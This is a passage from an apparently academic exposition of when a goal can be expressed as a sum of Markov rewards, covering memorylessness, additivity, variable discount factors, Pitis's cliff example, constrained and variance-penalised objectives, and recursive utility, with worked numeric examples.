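2. For a given step t, define a second function, u_t(h) = u(t·h). Its expected value ranks A and B in the way the agent ranks t·A and t·B.
3. By memorylessness, the agent ranks A and B in that way too. So u and u_t represent the same preferences over lotteries.
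4. Two such functions can differ only in their zero and unit, so u_t is a constant plus a positive multiple of u. Call the constant r(t) and the multiple γ(t).

The result is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Suppose three futures have utilities of 0, 4 and 10. The agent is indifferent between the middle future and a lottery that gives a 40 percent chance of the best and a 60 percent chance of the worst. By memorylessness, it is still indifferent when t comes before both options. If t followed by the worst future is worth 3, and t followed by the best is worth 11, then t followed by the middle one must be worth 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.2. Each of these three values equals 3 plus 0.8 times the utility of the future that follows t, so r(t) is 3 and γ(t) is 0.8. Without lotteries, the axiom would require only that the middle value fall between 3 and 11.

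Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a history of three steps:

r(t1) + γ(t1)r(t2) + γ(t1)γ(t2)r(t3)

The designer therefore needs only two numbers for each possible step, instead of one for each possible history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also prove that if the environment is Markov and every policy has a well-defined value, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

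This form of the axiom rules out a multiplier of zero, because if nothing after t mattered, the agent would be indifferent between t·A and t·B even when it preferred A to B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) allows both steps that preserve every ranking of futures and steps that make all futures equally good. A step of the second kind has a multiplier of zero and ends the task.

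They also work out what happens without continuity. A designer might think that even a tiny chance of a critically unsafe event outweighs any gain. Continuity then fails, because no coin toss between the best safe outcome and the unsafe one, however weighted, is exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome. The four-step argument still works, but each reward becomes a list of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break a tie.

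### Which separability survives

With memoryless preferences, the past does not affect how the agent ranks futures. But the future can affect how it ranks present steps:

| First step | Reward | Multiplier | Utility if the rest is worth 0 | Utility if the rest is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 11 |
| b | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

This agent prefers b to a when nothing of value follows, but prefers a to b when a future worth 10 follows. Within each comparison, both options have the same future, so the agent violates separability across periods. No rescaling of u can make its preferences additive, because the ranking of a and b reverses.

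In the sums of Debreu and Koopmans, the weight on the second period's reward depends only on the date. For this agent, the weight is 0.8 after step a and 0.5 after step b. The agent still keeps to its plans because it ranks the possible futures the same way before and after the first step. Strotz's argument for exponential discounting doesn't apply to it because its weights depend on more than delay. This agent is memoryless but not separable, the reverse of the hyperbolic agent from the previous section.

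Economists knew this form of utility well before computer scientists took it up. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, considered endless consumption streams and assumed that past consumption does not affect preferences over lotteries on future consumption. The utility of consuming c now and then receiving the stream y is

U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y)

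where v plays the part of the reward and B the part of the multiplier. Epstein then added the reverse condition, that later consumption does not affect preferences over lotteries on the first two periods. The two conditions together make B constant, which gives the ordinary discounted sum. The added condition looks mild, but as Epstein notes, it makes a large difference. With it, every set of periods is separable from the rest. Without it, the rate of discount can vary with consumption.

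A variable multiplier also changes an agent's attitude to combining risks. Suppose consuming 1 today has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.5, while consuming nothing has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.9. Tomorrow is the last day, and consuming 1 then is worth 1. If a coin toss decides between consuming 1 on both days and nothing on either, the expected utility is half of 1.5, or 0.75. If it decides between consuming 1 only today and only tomorrow, the expected utility is half of 1.9, or 0.95. Epstein shows that an agent whose multiplier falls as consumption rises generally dislikes gambles that concentrate good outcomes. This could also explain the students' choices in the Singapore experiment described earlier.

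### When utility is a plain sum

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also ask what would make every multiplier equal 1, so that utility is just the sum of the rewards. Debreu's theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires that any first part can go with any second part, and many sequences of steps are impossible. For example, a robot that ends one step in the kitchen can't begin the next in the garage.

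Their answer is an axiom they call additivity. Suppose one lottery gives t·A with probability p and C otherwise, and another gives t·B with probability p and D otherwise, where C and D may be quite different. Additivity requires that replacing t with any other past in both lotteries leave their ranking unchanged. Memorylessness is the special case in which C and D are the same and the replacement is an empty past.

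To see why this forces the multiplier to be 1, let h be a future worth 10 and consider an even chance of h or nothing. The agent is obviously indifferent between "h if heads, nothing if tails" and "nothing if heads, h if tails". Now put step a in front of whatever comes up on heads. By additivity, the agent must still be indifferent between these lotteries:

- a followed by h if heads, nothing if tails.
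- a alone if heads, h if tails.

With the numbers in the table above, the first lottery is worth half of 11, or 5.5, and the second is worth half of 13, or 6.5. The agent violates additivity because it dislikes the delay of h in the first lottery. In general, the two lotteries have equal value only if r(a) + γ(a)u(h) equals r(a) + u(h), so γ(a) must be 1. Epstein uses the same kind of comparison to define impatience under risk. An impatient agent always prefers that the extra step delay the worse of two futures.

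R. F. Meyer proposed a related axiom in 1976. It requires an agent to be indifferent to exchanging the futures of two equally likely pasts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that this axiom can replace additivity if preferences are memoryless. The agent in the table also violates it. An even chance of a followed by 10 or b followed by 0 is worth 8 to the agent, but an even chance of a followed by 0 or b followed by 10 is worth 6.5.

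One can reconcile ordinary discounting with additivity by moving the discounting into the environment. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10 percent chance that the interaction ends after each step. For example, a reward of 1 per step is worth 10 either way.

### Temporal gamma-indifference and the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues replace the even odds in such comparisons with odds that offset impatience. Their axiom, temporal gamma-indifference, requires that each step t have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for which the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries, whatever A and B are:

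- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B.
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A.

For step a, γ is 0.8, so the probabilities are 5/9 and 4/9. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, the first lottery has an expected utility of 5/9 × 11 + 4/9 × 0 = 6.11. The second has an expected utility of 5/9 × 3 + 4/9 × 10, which is also 6.11.

Their Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four expected-utility axioms exactly when some Markov reward r and discount function γ represent them through u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The proof is short. If B is the empty history, which has utility 0, then multiplying the indifference by 1 + γ(t) gives

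u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A)

and the reward r(t) is simply u(t), the utility of the step on its own. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The proof is short partly because temporal gamma-indifference already contains the discount factor. Memorylessness gives a better reason to accept the formula, since it mentions no numbers and the argument derives the multiplier. According to Bowling and colleagues, given the expected-utility axioms, temporal gamma-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any nonnegative number, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. The first equivalence needs a small correction, because their proof covers only positive γ(t), and a step with γ(t) = 0 violates memorylessness in its original form. Apart from such final steps, temporal gamma-indifference adds to memorylessness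 only the requirement that γ(t) be at most 1.

The theorem covers the main objectives in reinforcement learning. A constant γ below 1 gives the discounted return, and a γ of 1 gives the total or average reward. In tasks with separate episodes, γ drops to 0 when an episode ends, so it isn't strictly constant even if it is the same at all other steps. To get a single discount factor, Shakerinava and colleagues require the indifference to hold with the same γ for every step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) makes a similar change under the name "Fixed Discount Indifference".

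Bowling and colleagues also describe how to construct the rewards from an agent's choices. They use lotteries between the best and worst options to measure the utility u of a step t and of t·t, which is t taken twice. The discount factor is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. Step a is worth 3 once and 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 twice, so the formula gives 5.4/3 − 1 = 0.8. The formula fails when t has a reward of zero, because it divides by u(t). In that case, one would have to place t before some other history.

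Whether these results confirm the reward hypothesis depends on how one defines "sum" and "goal". Bowling and colleagues accept a discount that varies from step to step, so they consider the hypothesis true for all goals that satisfy their five axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh require a plain sum, and therefore additivity. They also point out that the hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is a single desired policy that picks a definite action in each state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it, although this reward doesn't distinguish worse departures from milder ones.

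Extending preferences from finite histories to agents that never stop requires another assumption. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if the first policy's expected total is at least as high at every horizon beyond some point. This can leave two policies unranked. For example, neither policy stays ahead if one's total alternates forever between 1 and −1 and the other's is always 0.

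### Pitis's seven axioms

Both papers build on *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), which derived a variable discount factor from preferences over prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy for acting from then on. Pitis chose prospects because a history records only what happened. If an agent crosses a dangerous area and happens to avoid harm, the history doesn't show what the agent would have done if things had gone wrong. A policy alone isn't enough either, since one policy may be better than another in some states and worse in others.

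The seven axioms are:

- Asymmetry: the agent never strictly prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Negative transitivity: if it doesn't strictly prefer A to B, or B to C, it doesn't strictly prefer A to C.
- Independence, as above.
- Continuity, as above.
- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce the same course of events from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
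- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two plans for what to do after an action the same way before it takes the action and just after, when it doesn't yet know how the environment will respond.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

The first four produce a utility function U. Dynamic consistency then does the work of memorylessness. Before and after action a in state s, U must represent the same preferences over plans, so the two sets of utilities can differ only in zero and unit. This gives

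U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected value of U(s′, Π)

where Π is the policy that the agent follows after a, and s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman relation, the recursive formula on which most reinforcement learning relies, except that the discount factor Γ can depend on the state and the action.

Horizon continuity links two views of discounting. As Rawat explains, economists treat the discount factor as part of an agent's preferences, while in reinforcement learning it also makes repeated value calculations converge. Pitis proves that if there are finitely many states and the available policies differ enough in value, horizon continuity makes the combined weight on distant steps shrink to zero. The convergence then follows from a condition on preferences.

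An agent only ever chooses between policies that start from its current state, so comparisons between prospects with different starting states are hypothetical. Pitis suggests imagining a designer who doesn't know which state the agent will start in, but concedes that there is no obvious way to observe such preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid some of this difficulty by using finite histories, and they need only one axiom beyond the four of expected utility.

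Pitis also assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the earlier history. If they do, one can build new states by grouping histories that end in the same original state and lead the agent to rank all plans alike, but there may be infinitely many groups. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops this idea for tasks with a fixed end. Two histories belong in the same group only if every plan is equally good after either one and they remain equivalent after any shared next step. Haskell proves that a recursive value requires at least this much added memory. The result doesn't require expected utility, so it also covers agents whose attitude to risk changes with experience.

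### The cliff example

Pitis's example of preferences that no constant discount factor fits involves an agent walking forever along the side of a cliff. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The designer assigns the utilities in the middle column:

| Route | Designer's utility | Value with a constant gamma of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
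| Middle path, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path for one step, then jump to low | 70 | 70 |
| High path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path for one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

With a constant gamma, the first five rows determine all the rewards. Taking one step on the middle path before a future worth 80 gives a total value of 70, so the step's reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Repeating that step forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Taking one step on the high path before a future worth 70 gives a total value of 60, so its reward is −3, and repeating it forever is worth −30. The model therefore ranks the middle path above the high one, but the designer prefers the high path.

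Changing γ does not help. The reward for a step is 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. The difference is 10(1 − γ) per step, which adds up to 10 over an endless walk once later steps are discounted. So for every γ below 1, the model assigns the middle path a value 10 higher than the high path, whereas the designer values it at 50 less.

A variable discount factor fits all seven rows. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, one step followed by a future worth 70 is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying on the path forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. If a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, one step followed by a future worth 80 is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70, and staying forever is worth 0. The other steps keep a factor of 0.9 and the same rewards as in the constant model.

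The example shows that the seven axioms allow such preferences, but Pitis invented the utilities, so it doesn't show that actual designers have them. A designer could also get the same utilities from a plain sum of rewards that are already discounted, an idea from Bowling and colleagues. Successive steps on the high path would then earn 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, which add up to 50. But these rewards depend on how long the agent has been on the path, so someone has to keep track of that.

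### Matching the best policy but misranking others

A constant discount factor can still lead an agent to the right policy. Pitis proves that for any gamma of at least 0 and less than 1, exactly one reward function gives the best policy, and any single departure from it, values that match the designer's utilities. The reward for an action is the highest utility available after taking it, minus gamma times the expected highest utility from the next state. With a gamma of 0.9, this produces the rewards for the constant model of the cliff. In both models, the best policy is to reach the low path as soon as possible.

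The constant model causes trouble when the agent doesn't find the best policy. Suppose the agent never discovers the jump from the middle path to the low one. Under the constant model, staying on the high path is worth −30, while dropping to the middle path and staying there is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20. The agent therefore drops. By the designer's utilities, it has exchanged a route worth 50 for one worth −2.

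Pitis finds that, in the constant model, a smaller shortfall for the agent doesn't guarantee a smaller loss for the designer. This matters because agents in complicated environments seldom find the best policy. Any optimal behavior that fits the seven axioms also fits a constant discount factor with suitable rewards, so only choices among inferior options can show an observer that the factor varies.

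### Discount factors above 1

Pitis's axioms allow some actions to have a factor above 1, which makes whatever follows them count for more. Epstein and Meyer derived nearly the same recursion but concluded that the factor cannot exceed 1, because they assumed that utility is bounded. If a step has a factor of 1.2 and comes 20 times in a row before two futures that differ in utility by 10, the difference grows to about 383. With more repetitions, it exceeds any bound.

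Epstein's assumptions also rule out a factor of exactly 1. The utility U of consuming the same amount c forever must satisfy U = v(c) + B(c)U. If B(c) were 1, v(c) would have to be 0, so consuming c for any number of periods before a stream would leave the stream's utility unchanged. But Epstein's continuity assumption makes the distant future negligible, so as the number of periods of c grows, the utility of the combined stream must approach that of consuming c forever. Every stream would then be exactly as good as consuming c forever, and the agent would be indifferent among all streams.

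Pitis replies that these arguments require the agent to rank sequences that may never occur. A chess program has no reason to evaluate a game in which White makes the same opening pawn move on every turn. The objection is weaker against Epstein, who considered consumption streams, because someone can consume the same amount in every period. The case for a limit of 1 on every step is weak in an environment that restricts which steps can follow which. Bowling and colleagues include the limit in their axiom, while Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do not impose it.

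A variation on the cliff shows how a factor above 1 can be harmless. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and then jumps to the low path, for a utility of 80. A step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.2. The utility U of trying to stay must satisfy

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

so U is 182.5. A walk that stayed on the high path forever would have an infinite total, but its probability is zero.

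Factors above 1 cause more problems for agents that choose at random. A softmax agent gives every action some chance but favors better ones, and a parameter β controls how strongly. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives such an agent a utility bonus for having options, which makes a choice worth more than a lottery with the same probabilities. This bonus violates independence, so Pitis applies that axiom only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. The Bellman relation with a variable factor still holds for any fixed plan.

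Suppose such an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action, with a reward of 10 and a factor of 0.5, and a risky one, with a reward of −25 and a factor of 2. Always taking the safe action is best, with a value of 20. But if β is below about 0.38, the softmax agent's value has no finite solution. The bonus for having the risky option raises the value of the future, which raises the value of the risky option by twice as much, and so on without limit. Horizon continuity excludes this case because always taking the risky action would give successive rewards weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the distant future would never become negligible.

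## Goals that no sum of rewards can express without memory

According to the Markov reward theorem in the previous section, a Markov reward can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies five axioms. A goal that no Markov reward can express therefore violates at least one of them. Giving the agent a memory makes up for some of these violations but not others.

### A different action in each state

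Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. The designer wants it to turn different ways in the two rooms, so left-right and right-left are equally good, and left-left and right-right are equally bad. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express a goal of this kind.

Suppose an agent turns left or right in each of two rooms. A Markov reward gives a fixed amount for each turn in each room. Left-right and right-left together contain one left turn and one right turn in each room, and so do left-left and right-right. Both pairs must therefore have the same total value, with or without discounting. If left-right and right-left are worth 10 each, left-left and right-right must total 20, so they can't both be worth less than left-right and right-left.

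The goal violates memorylessness because the better second turn is the opposite of the first. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to temporal gamma-indifference. The goal could satisfy this axiom only if the multipliers for the two possible first turns had opposite signs, but the axiom doesn't allow negative multipliers.

Some goals become expressible if the designer requires only that acceptable plans have higher values than unacceptable ones, without requiring the acceptable plans to be equally good. Suppose that only right-right is unacceptable. A reward of 1 for every left turn gives left-left a value of 2, left-right and right-left a value of 1, and right-right a value of 0. But no Markov reward can make the three acceptable plans equally good without making right-right just as good.

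In a more natural example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share of inexpressible sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that inexpressible goals are common among random ones, but not how often designers want such goals.

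### A limit on a second reward

Designers often want an agent to collect as much reward as it can while keeping some other quantity within a limit. Such problems have one reward to maximize and others that restrict which policies are allowed. Szepesvári used them to challenge the reward hypothesis in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that chooses L or R twice and receives two kinds of reward. The totals of the first and second rewards are (1, −1) for LL, (0, −1) for LR, (1, −1) for RL, and (0, 1) for RR. The agent should maximize the expected total of the first reward while keeping the expected total of the second at zero or above. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain.

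| Lottery | Expected first reward | Expected second reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Even chance of A or RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The agent prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But when a coin toss may replace either one with RR, the agent violates independence by preferring the mixture that contains B.

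The goal also violates continuity. An even chance of LR or RR stays within the limit and has an expected first reward of 0, so it ranks below A and above LL. No mixture of A and LL is exactly as good, because any chance of LL breaks the limit. (Bowling and colleagues use RR instead of LL in this argument, but RR satisfies the limit.)

A single reward that adds w times the second reward to the first cannot replace the limit. Under this reward, LL is worth 1 − w and RR is worth w. The best plan within the limit is an even chance of LL or RR, but the agent always chooses LL if w is below 0.5 and RR if w is above 0.5. At 0.5, it is indifferent among all mixtures of the two, including those that break the limit.

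Memory can't solve this problem because the limit applies to an average over possible histories, and a record of one history can't show whether the agent has kept to it. An agent can use memory to stay within a limit that every history must satisfy, such as a fixed supply of fuel, by tracking how much it has used.

### A penalty on variance

Some designers want an agent's total reward to be predictable as well as high. They might value a policy at its expected total minus four times the variance of the total. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the policy's value is 0.5. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, so the value is 1. The best second choice therefore depends on the first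 reward. No Markov reward can express this goal, because under any Markov reward at least one optimal policy ignores the past.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal gamma-indifference and propose adding the missing information to the state. This fix works in this environment, where the designer can penalize the squared distance between the total and 1. But a variance penalty also violates independence. The agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, yet it prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0, even though the gamble can't yield less than 0. With the penalty, the gamble is worth 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5.

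No utility function over histories can represent such preferences in general. But in a particular environment, penalizing squared distance from a fixed number leads to the right policy if the number equals the expected total under that policy, so the designer must choose a new number for each environment.

The agent may also fail to carry out its plan. After receiving 1, it chooses between a guaranteed total of 1 and a guaranteed total of 2. If it recalculates the variance penalty at that point, it takes the 2.

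### The best reward instead of the sum

In a search for new drugs, the best compound matters more than the total quality of all the compounds tested. An agent that values a history by its highest reward is indifferent between rewards of 3 and 6 if it has already received an 8, but prefers the 6 if it has received nothing. This dependence on past rewards violates memorylessness and separability across periods.

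An agent that cares only about its highest reward needs no memory if nothing is left to chance, because choosing the future with the highest reward is always at least as good as any other choice. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent can need to remember its best reward so far. Suppose it must choose between a certain reward of 6 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10. If it has received nothing so far, it should take the 6, because the gamble would leave it with an average of 5. If its best reward so far is 5, it should gamble, because its highest reward would then be either 5 or 10, for an average of 7.5.

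Developers of language models face a similar problem when a model makes several attempts at a task and only the best one counts. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) gives an example with two attempts. Suppose a safe method has a 90 percent chance of scoring 0.5, a risky one has a 25 percent chance of scoring 1, and both score 0 otherwise. The best fixed plan uses each method once and has an expected best score of 0.5875. A better plan tries the safe method first, then switches to the risky one if the first attempt succeeds or repeats the safe one if it fails, for an expected best score of 0.6075.

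The gain from memory can be larger. Poiani and colleagues prove that for some tasks with many attempts, the best policy with memory scores about 24 percent more than any policy without it, even one that can treat each attempt differently.

### Paying for changes in utility

The previous section's method of rewarding an agent with the change in utility at each step works for any goal that satisfies the four expected-utility axioms, provided the state includes everything the utility depends on. The intermediate utilities cancel in the sum of these rewards.

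In the example of the two rooms, the state must record the first turn, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its second turn is different. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express this goal. A reward machine has a finite number of memory states that determine the reward for each step. For an agent that values its best reward, the state must record the best reward so far, and the new reward for each step is any improvement on that record. Rewards of 5, 3 and 8 become 5, 0 and 3, which add up to 8.

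The same method works for the agent that wants its rewards over three days to total 10. Its utility is minus the distance between the total and 10, so it starts at −10. Each payment is the amount by which the day's reward reduces the distance:

| Original rewards | Running total | Payments | Sum of payments | Final distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 4 |
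| (2, 2, 0) | 2, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 6 |
| (6, 0, 8) | 6, 6, 14 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 8) | 2, 4, 12 | 2, 2, 4 | 8 | 2 |

The sum of payments is always 10 minus the final distance, so an agent that maximizes it makes the choices the designer wants. The final reward of 8 earns 0 in the stream where it takes the total from 6 to 14, and 4 in the stream where it takes the total from 4 to 12. The payments are additive, but the agent's preferences over the original rewards still violate separability.

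*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when rewards for improvement are discounted, the intermediate values don't cancel exactly. With a gamma of 0.9, the agent values (9.5, 0, 0) at 9.5 and (6, 0, 4) at 6 + 0.81 × 4 = 9.24, so it prefers to miss the target. If every task has the same length, the designer can fix this by giving reward only at the end. Another fix is to make each reward gamma times the new utility, minus the old utility, so that the intermediate values cancel again. The first stream is then worth 9.64 and the second 10, so the agent prefers to reach the target.

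*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* covers targets for the discounted total itself. It adds a number called the stock to the state and updates it by the rule

new stock = (old stock + reward) ÷ gamma

For a target of 10, the stock starts at −10. After a reward of 6, the agent is 4 short. The next reward counts for only 0.9 of its size, so the agent needs 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.44 to close the gap, and the stock becomes −4.44. In the video game Pong, researchers could make a single trained agent finish with different scores by changing its starting stock.

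### Does memory make additivity empty?

With enough memory, the designer can turn any utility function over histories into a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially. Any agent that maximizes expected utility would also maximize an expected sum of rewards, so no set of choices could satisfy the expected-utility axioms but violate additivity.

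Additivity constrains an agent's behavior beyond what expected utility already requires only if we restrict what a reward may depend on. In Debreu's and Koopmans's theorems, each term depends only on what the agent receives in one period, and the agent with a target total violates additivity. If rewards may also depend on the running total, that agent satisfies additivity, but an agent that cares about the order of its earlier rewards may not. An experimenter can test whether order matters to an agent by bringing it to the same state and the same total by different routes and checking whether it makes the same choices afterward.

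Goals also differ in how much memory they need. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 10^30 possible streams of 30 rewards but only 271 possible totals, so tracking the total takes far less memory than remembering the whole stream. An agent that must never send the same message twice has to remember every message it has sent. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length.

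A goal can be hard to pursue even when it requires little memory. When the goal is to maximize the best score over K attempts, Poiani and colleagues show that the agent needs to remember only its best past score and its running total in the current attempt. Finding the exact best policy is still NP-hard, so no fast method is known for all cases, but an efficient method can get arbitrarily close. Learning a good policy from samples takes about K times as much data as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

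Rewards also differ in who can calculate them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards that an agent can work out from its own observations and rewards that a designer supplies, perhaps using information the agent lacks. In the two-room example, the agent can follow the plan left-right without remembering anything, and only the designer needs to know the first turn. The agent with a target has to know the running total itself, because otherwise it can't tell whether a final 8 will earn 4 or nothing. A reward that depends on the whole history may be too hard for either the agent or the designer to calculate.

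### Combining rewards without adding them

A designer can also keep the original states and rewards and replace the sum with another rule. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, point out that an agent can apply many such rules backward, one reward at a time, just as it calculates a discounted sum. For the highest discounted reward, the rule is

value = the larger of the current reward and gamma × the value of the rest

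To apply some rules for combining rewards, an agent must track more than one number. To find the mean of the rewards 2, 4 and 6, it works backward from the last reward, updating a count and a sum from (1, 6) to (2, 10) to (3, 12), then divides 12 by 3 to get 4. Tang and colleagues build such rules into standard learning algorithms by replacing the Bellman relation with a more general one.

This method can evaluate a given policy, but finding the best one is harder if the rule violates memorylessness. Suppose an agent ranks reward sequences by their mean. It first receives 0, then chooses between a single 6 and ten rewards of 5. If it counts only future rewards, it prefers the 6, because the mean is 6 rather than 5. But if it includes the initial 0, it prefers the ten 5s, because the mean is 4.55 rather than 3. No policy is best from both the start and the second step, so the agent needs to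 know what it has already received.

When rewards are random, an agent can also miscalculate the expected highest reward. If a reward of 5 is followed by an even chance of 0 or 8, the expected highest reward is 6.5. An agent that takes the larger of 5 and the expected future reward of 4 would get 5 instead. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for maximizing the highest reward had this error. They leave a full study of the difference for future work.

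Their experiments show that the choice of rule can greatly change behavior. In a lunar lander simulation, an agent that maximized its highest discounted reward used its engines aggressively and often risked a crash, while one that maximized its lowest reward descended cautiously. An agent trained on the discounted sum minus the variance of its rewards stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing and crashing both bring rewards of unusual size. This penalty depends on how rewards vary within a single history, so an agent can handle it with memory, unlike the penalty on how totals vary across possible histories.

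Tang and colleagues also trained an agent to maximize the Sharpe ratio of an investment portfolio, which compares the portfolio's return with the variability of that return. The agent averaged a ratio of 1.12 in the test period, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. With only five training runs and standard deviations from 0.79 to 1.22, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

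### Separating risk from time

Discounted expected utility uses the same utility function to compare periods and to compare the outcomes of a gamble. Suppose the function is a square root and there is no discounting. An even chance of 1 or 9 is as good as a certain 4, because the average of √1 and √9 is √4. For the same reason, the stream (1, 9) is as good as (4, 4). An agent that dislikes the gamble must therefore dislike the uneven stream to the same degree. But someone may reasonably avoid gambles without minding if their income varies from year to year.

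In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed preferences that can separate the two attitudes. At each date, the agent replaces the uncertain future with its certainty equivalent, the certain value that would be equally good, and then combines this with present consumption. In the version that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published in 1989, the value V of consuming c now and facing an uncertain future is

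V = ((1 − β)c^ρ + βM^ρ)^(1/ρ)

M = (the expected value of W^α)^(1/α)

Here W is the value the agent will have next period, M is the certainty equivalent of W, and β is the weight on the future. An agent with a lower ρ wants more strongly to smooth consumption, and one with a lower α is more averse to risk. If ρ and α are equal, the agent has ordinary discounted expected utility. If α is lower than ρ, the agent prefers to learn the outcome of a gamble early, as *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes.

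Suppose an agent values a prospect by adding present consumption to the certainty equivalent of future value, which it calculates by averaging the square roots of the possible values and squaring the result. It will consume 9 tomorrow, and a coin toss determines whether it consumes 0 or 16 the day after. If the toss takes place on the last day, the gamble is worth 4 tomorrow, so the prospect is worth 9 + 4 = 13. If the toss takes place tomorrow, the prospect will be worth either 9 or 25 then, and its certainty equivalent today is 16. The agent would give up some consumption to learn the result early, even though it can't use the information and the timing of the toss doesn't affect what it consumes.

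If histories record only consumption, both versions of the toss produce the same lottery over histories. They therefore have the same expected utility, and no reward function can represent a preference between them, however much memory it uses.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, state that no existing model has all three of the properties in their title for every choice:

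| Model | Time consistent | Separate attitudes to risk and time | Indifferent to when the agent learns outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected utility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kreps-Porteus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certainty equivalents for each date | Not in general | Yes | Yes |

The last model, which Selden developed with Stux, replaces the uncertain consumption on each date with a certainty equivalent and then adds up the results. It values the prospect above at 13 whenever the toss happens. But suppose a coin will be tossed tomorrow. If it lands tails, the agent gets 16 the day after. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between 10 at once and 9 the day after. Before the toss, planning to take the 10 is worth 2.5 + 4 = 6.5, while planning to wait for the 9 is worth 12.25, because it makes the last day's consumption safer. Once the coin lands heads, no risk remains, so the agent takes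 the 10 despite having planned to wait. Kubler and colleagues prove that such reversals disappear in some investment problems, for example when returns are independent over time and the utility functions have a suitable form.

Another compromise is to let the agent remember how much it has consumed so far. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its total consumption dislikes gambles but is indifferent to how a certain total is spread over time. For example, it values consuming 9 and then either 0 or 16, depending on a fair coin toss, as highly as a certain total of 16, regardless of when the toss takes place. It keeps to its plans if it remembers its running total. However, this only partly separates risk aversion from the desire to smooth consumption, because the agent's aversion to a gamble on one day depends on how much it consumes on the others.

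*A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) studies agents that value an uncertain future by a quantile, such as its median, instead of its expectation. Adding 9 to every outcome also adds 9 to any quantile, so the date of the toss in the example doesn't matter to such an agent.

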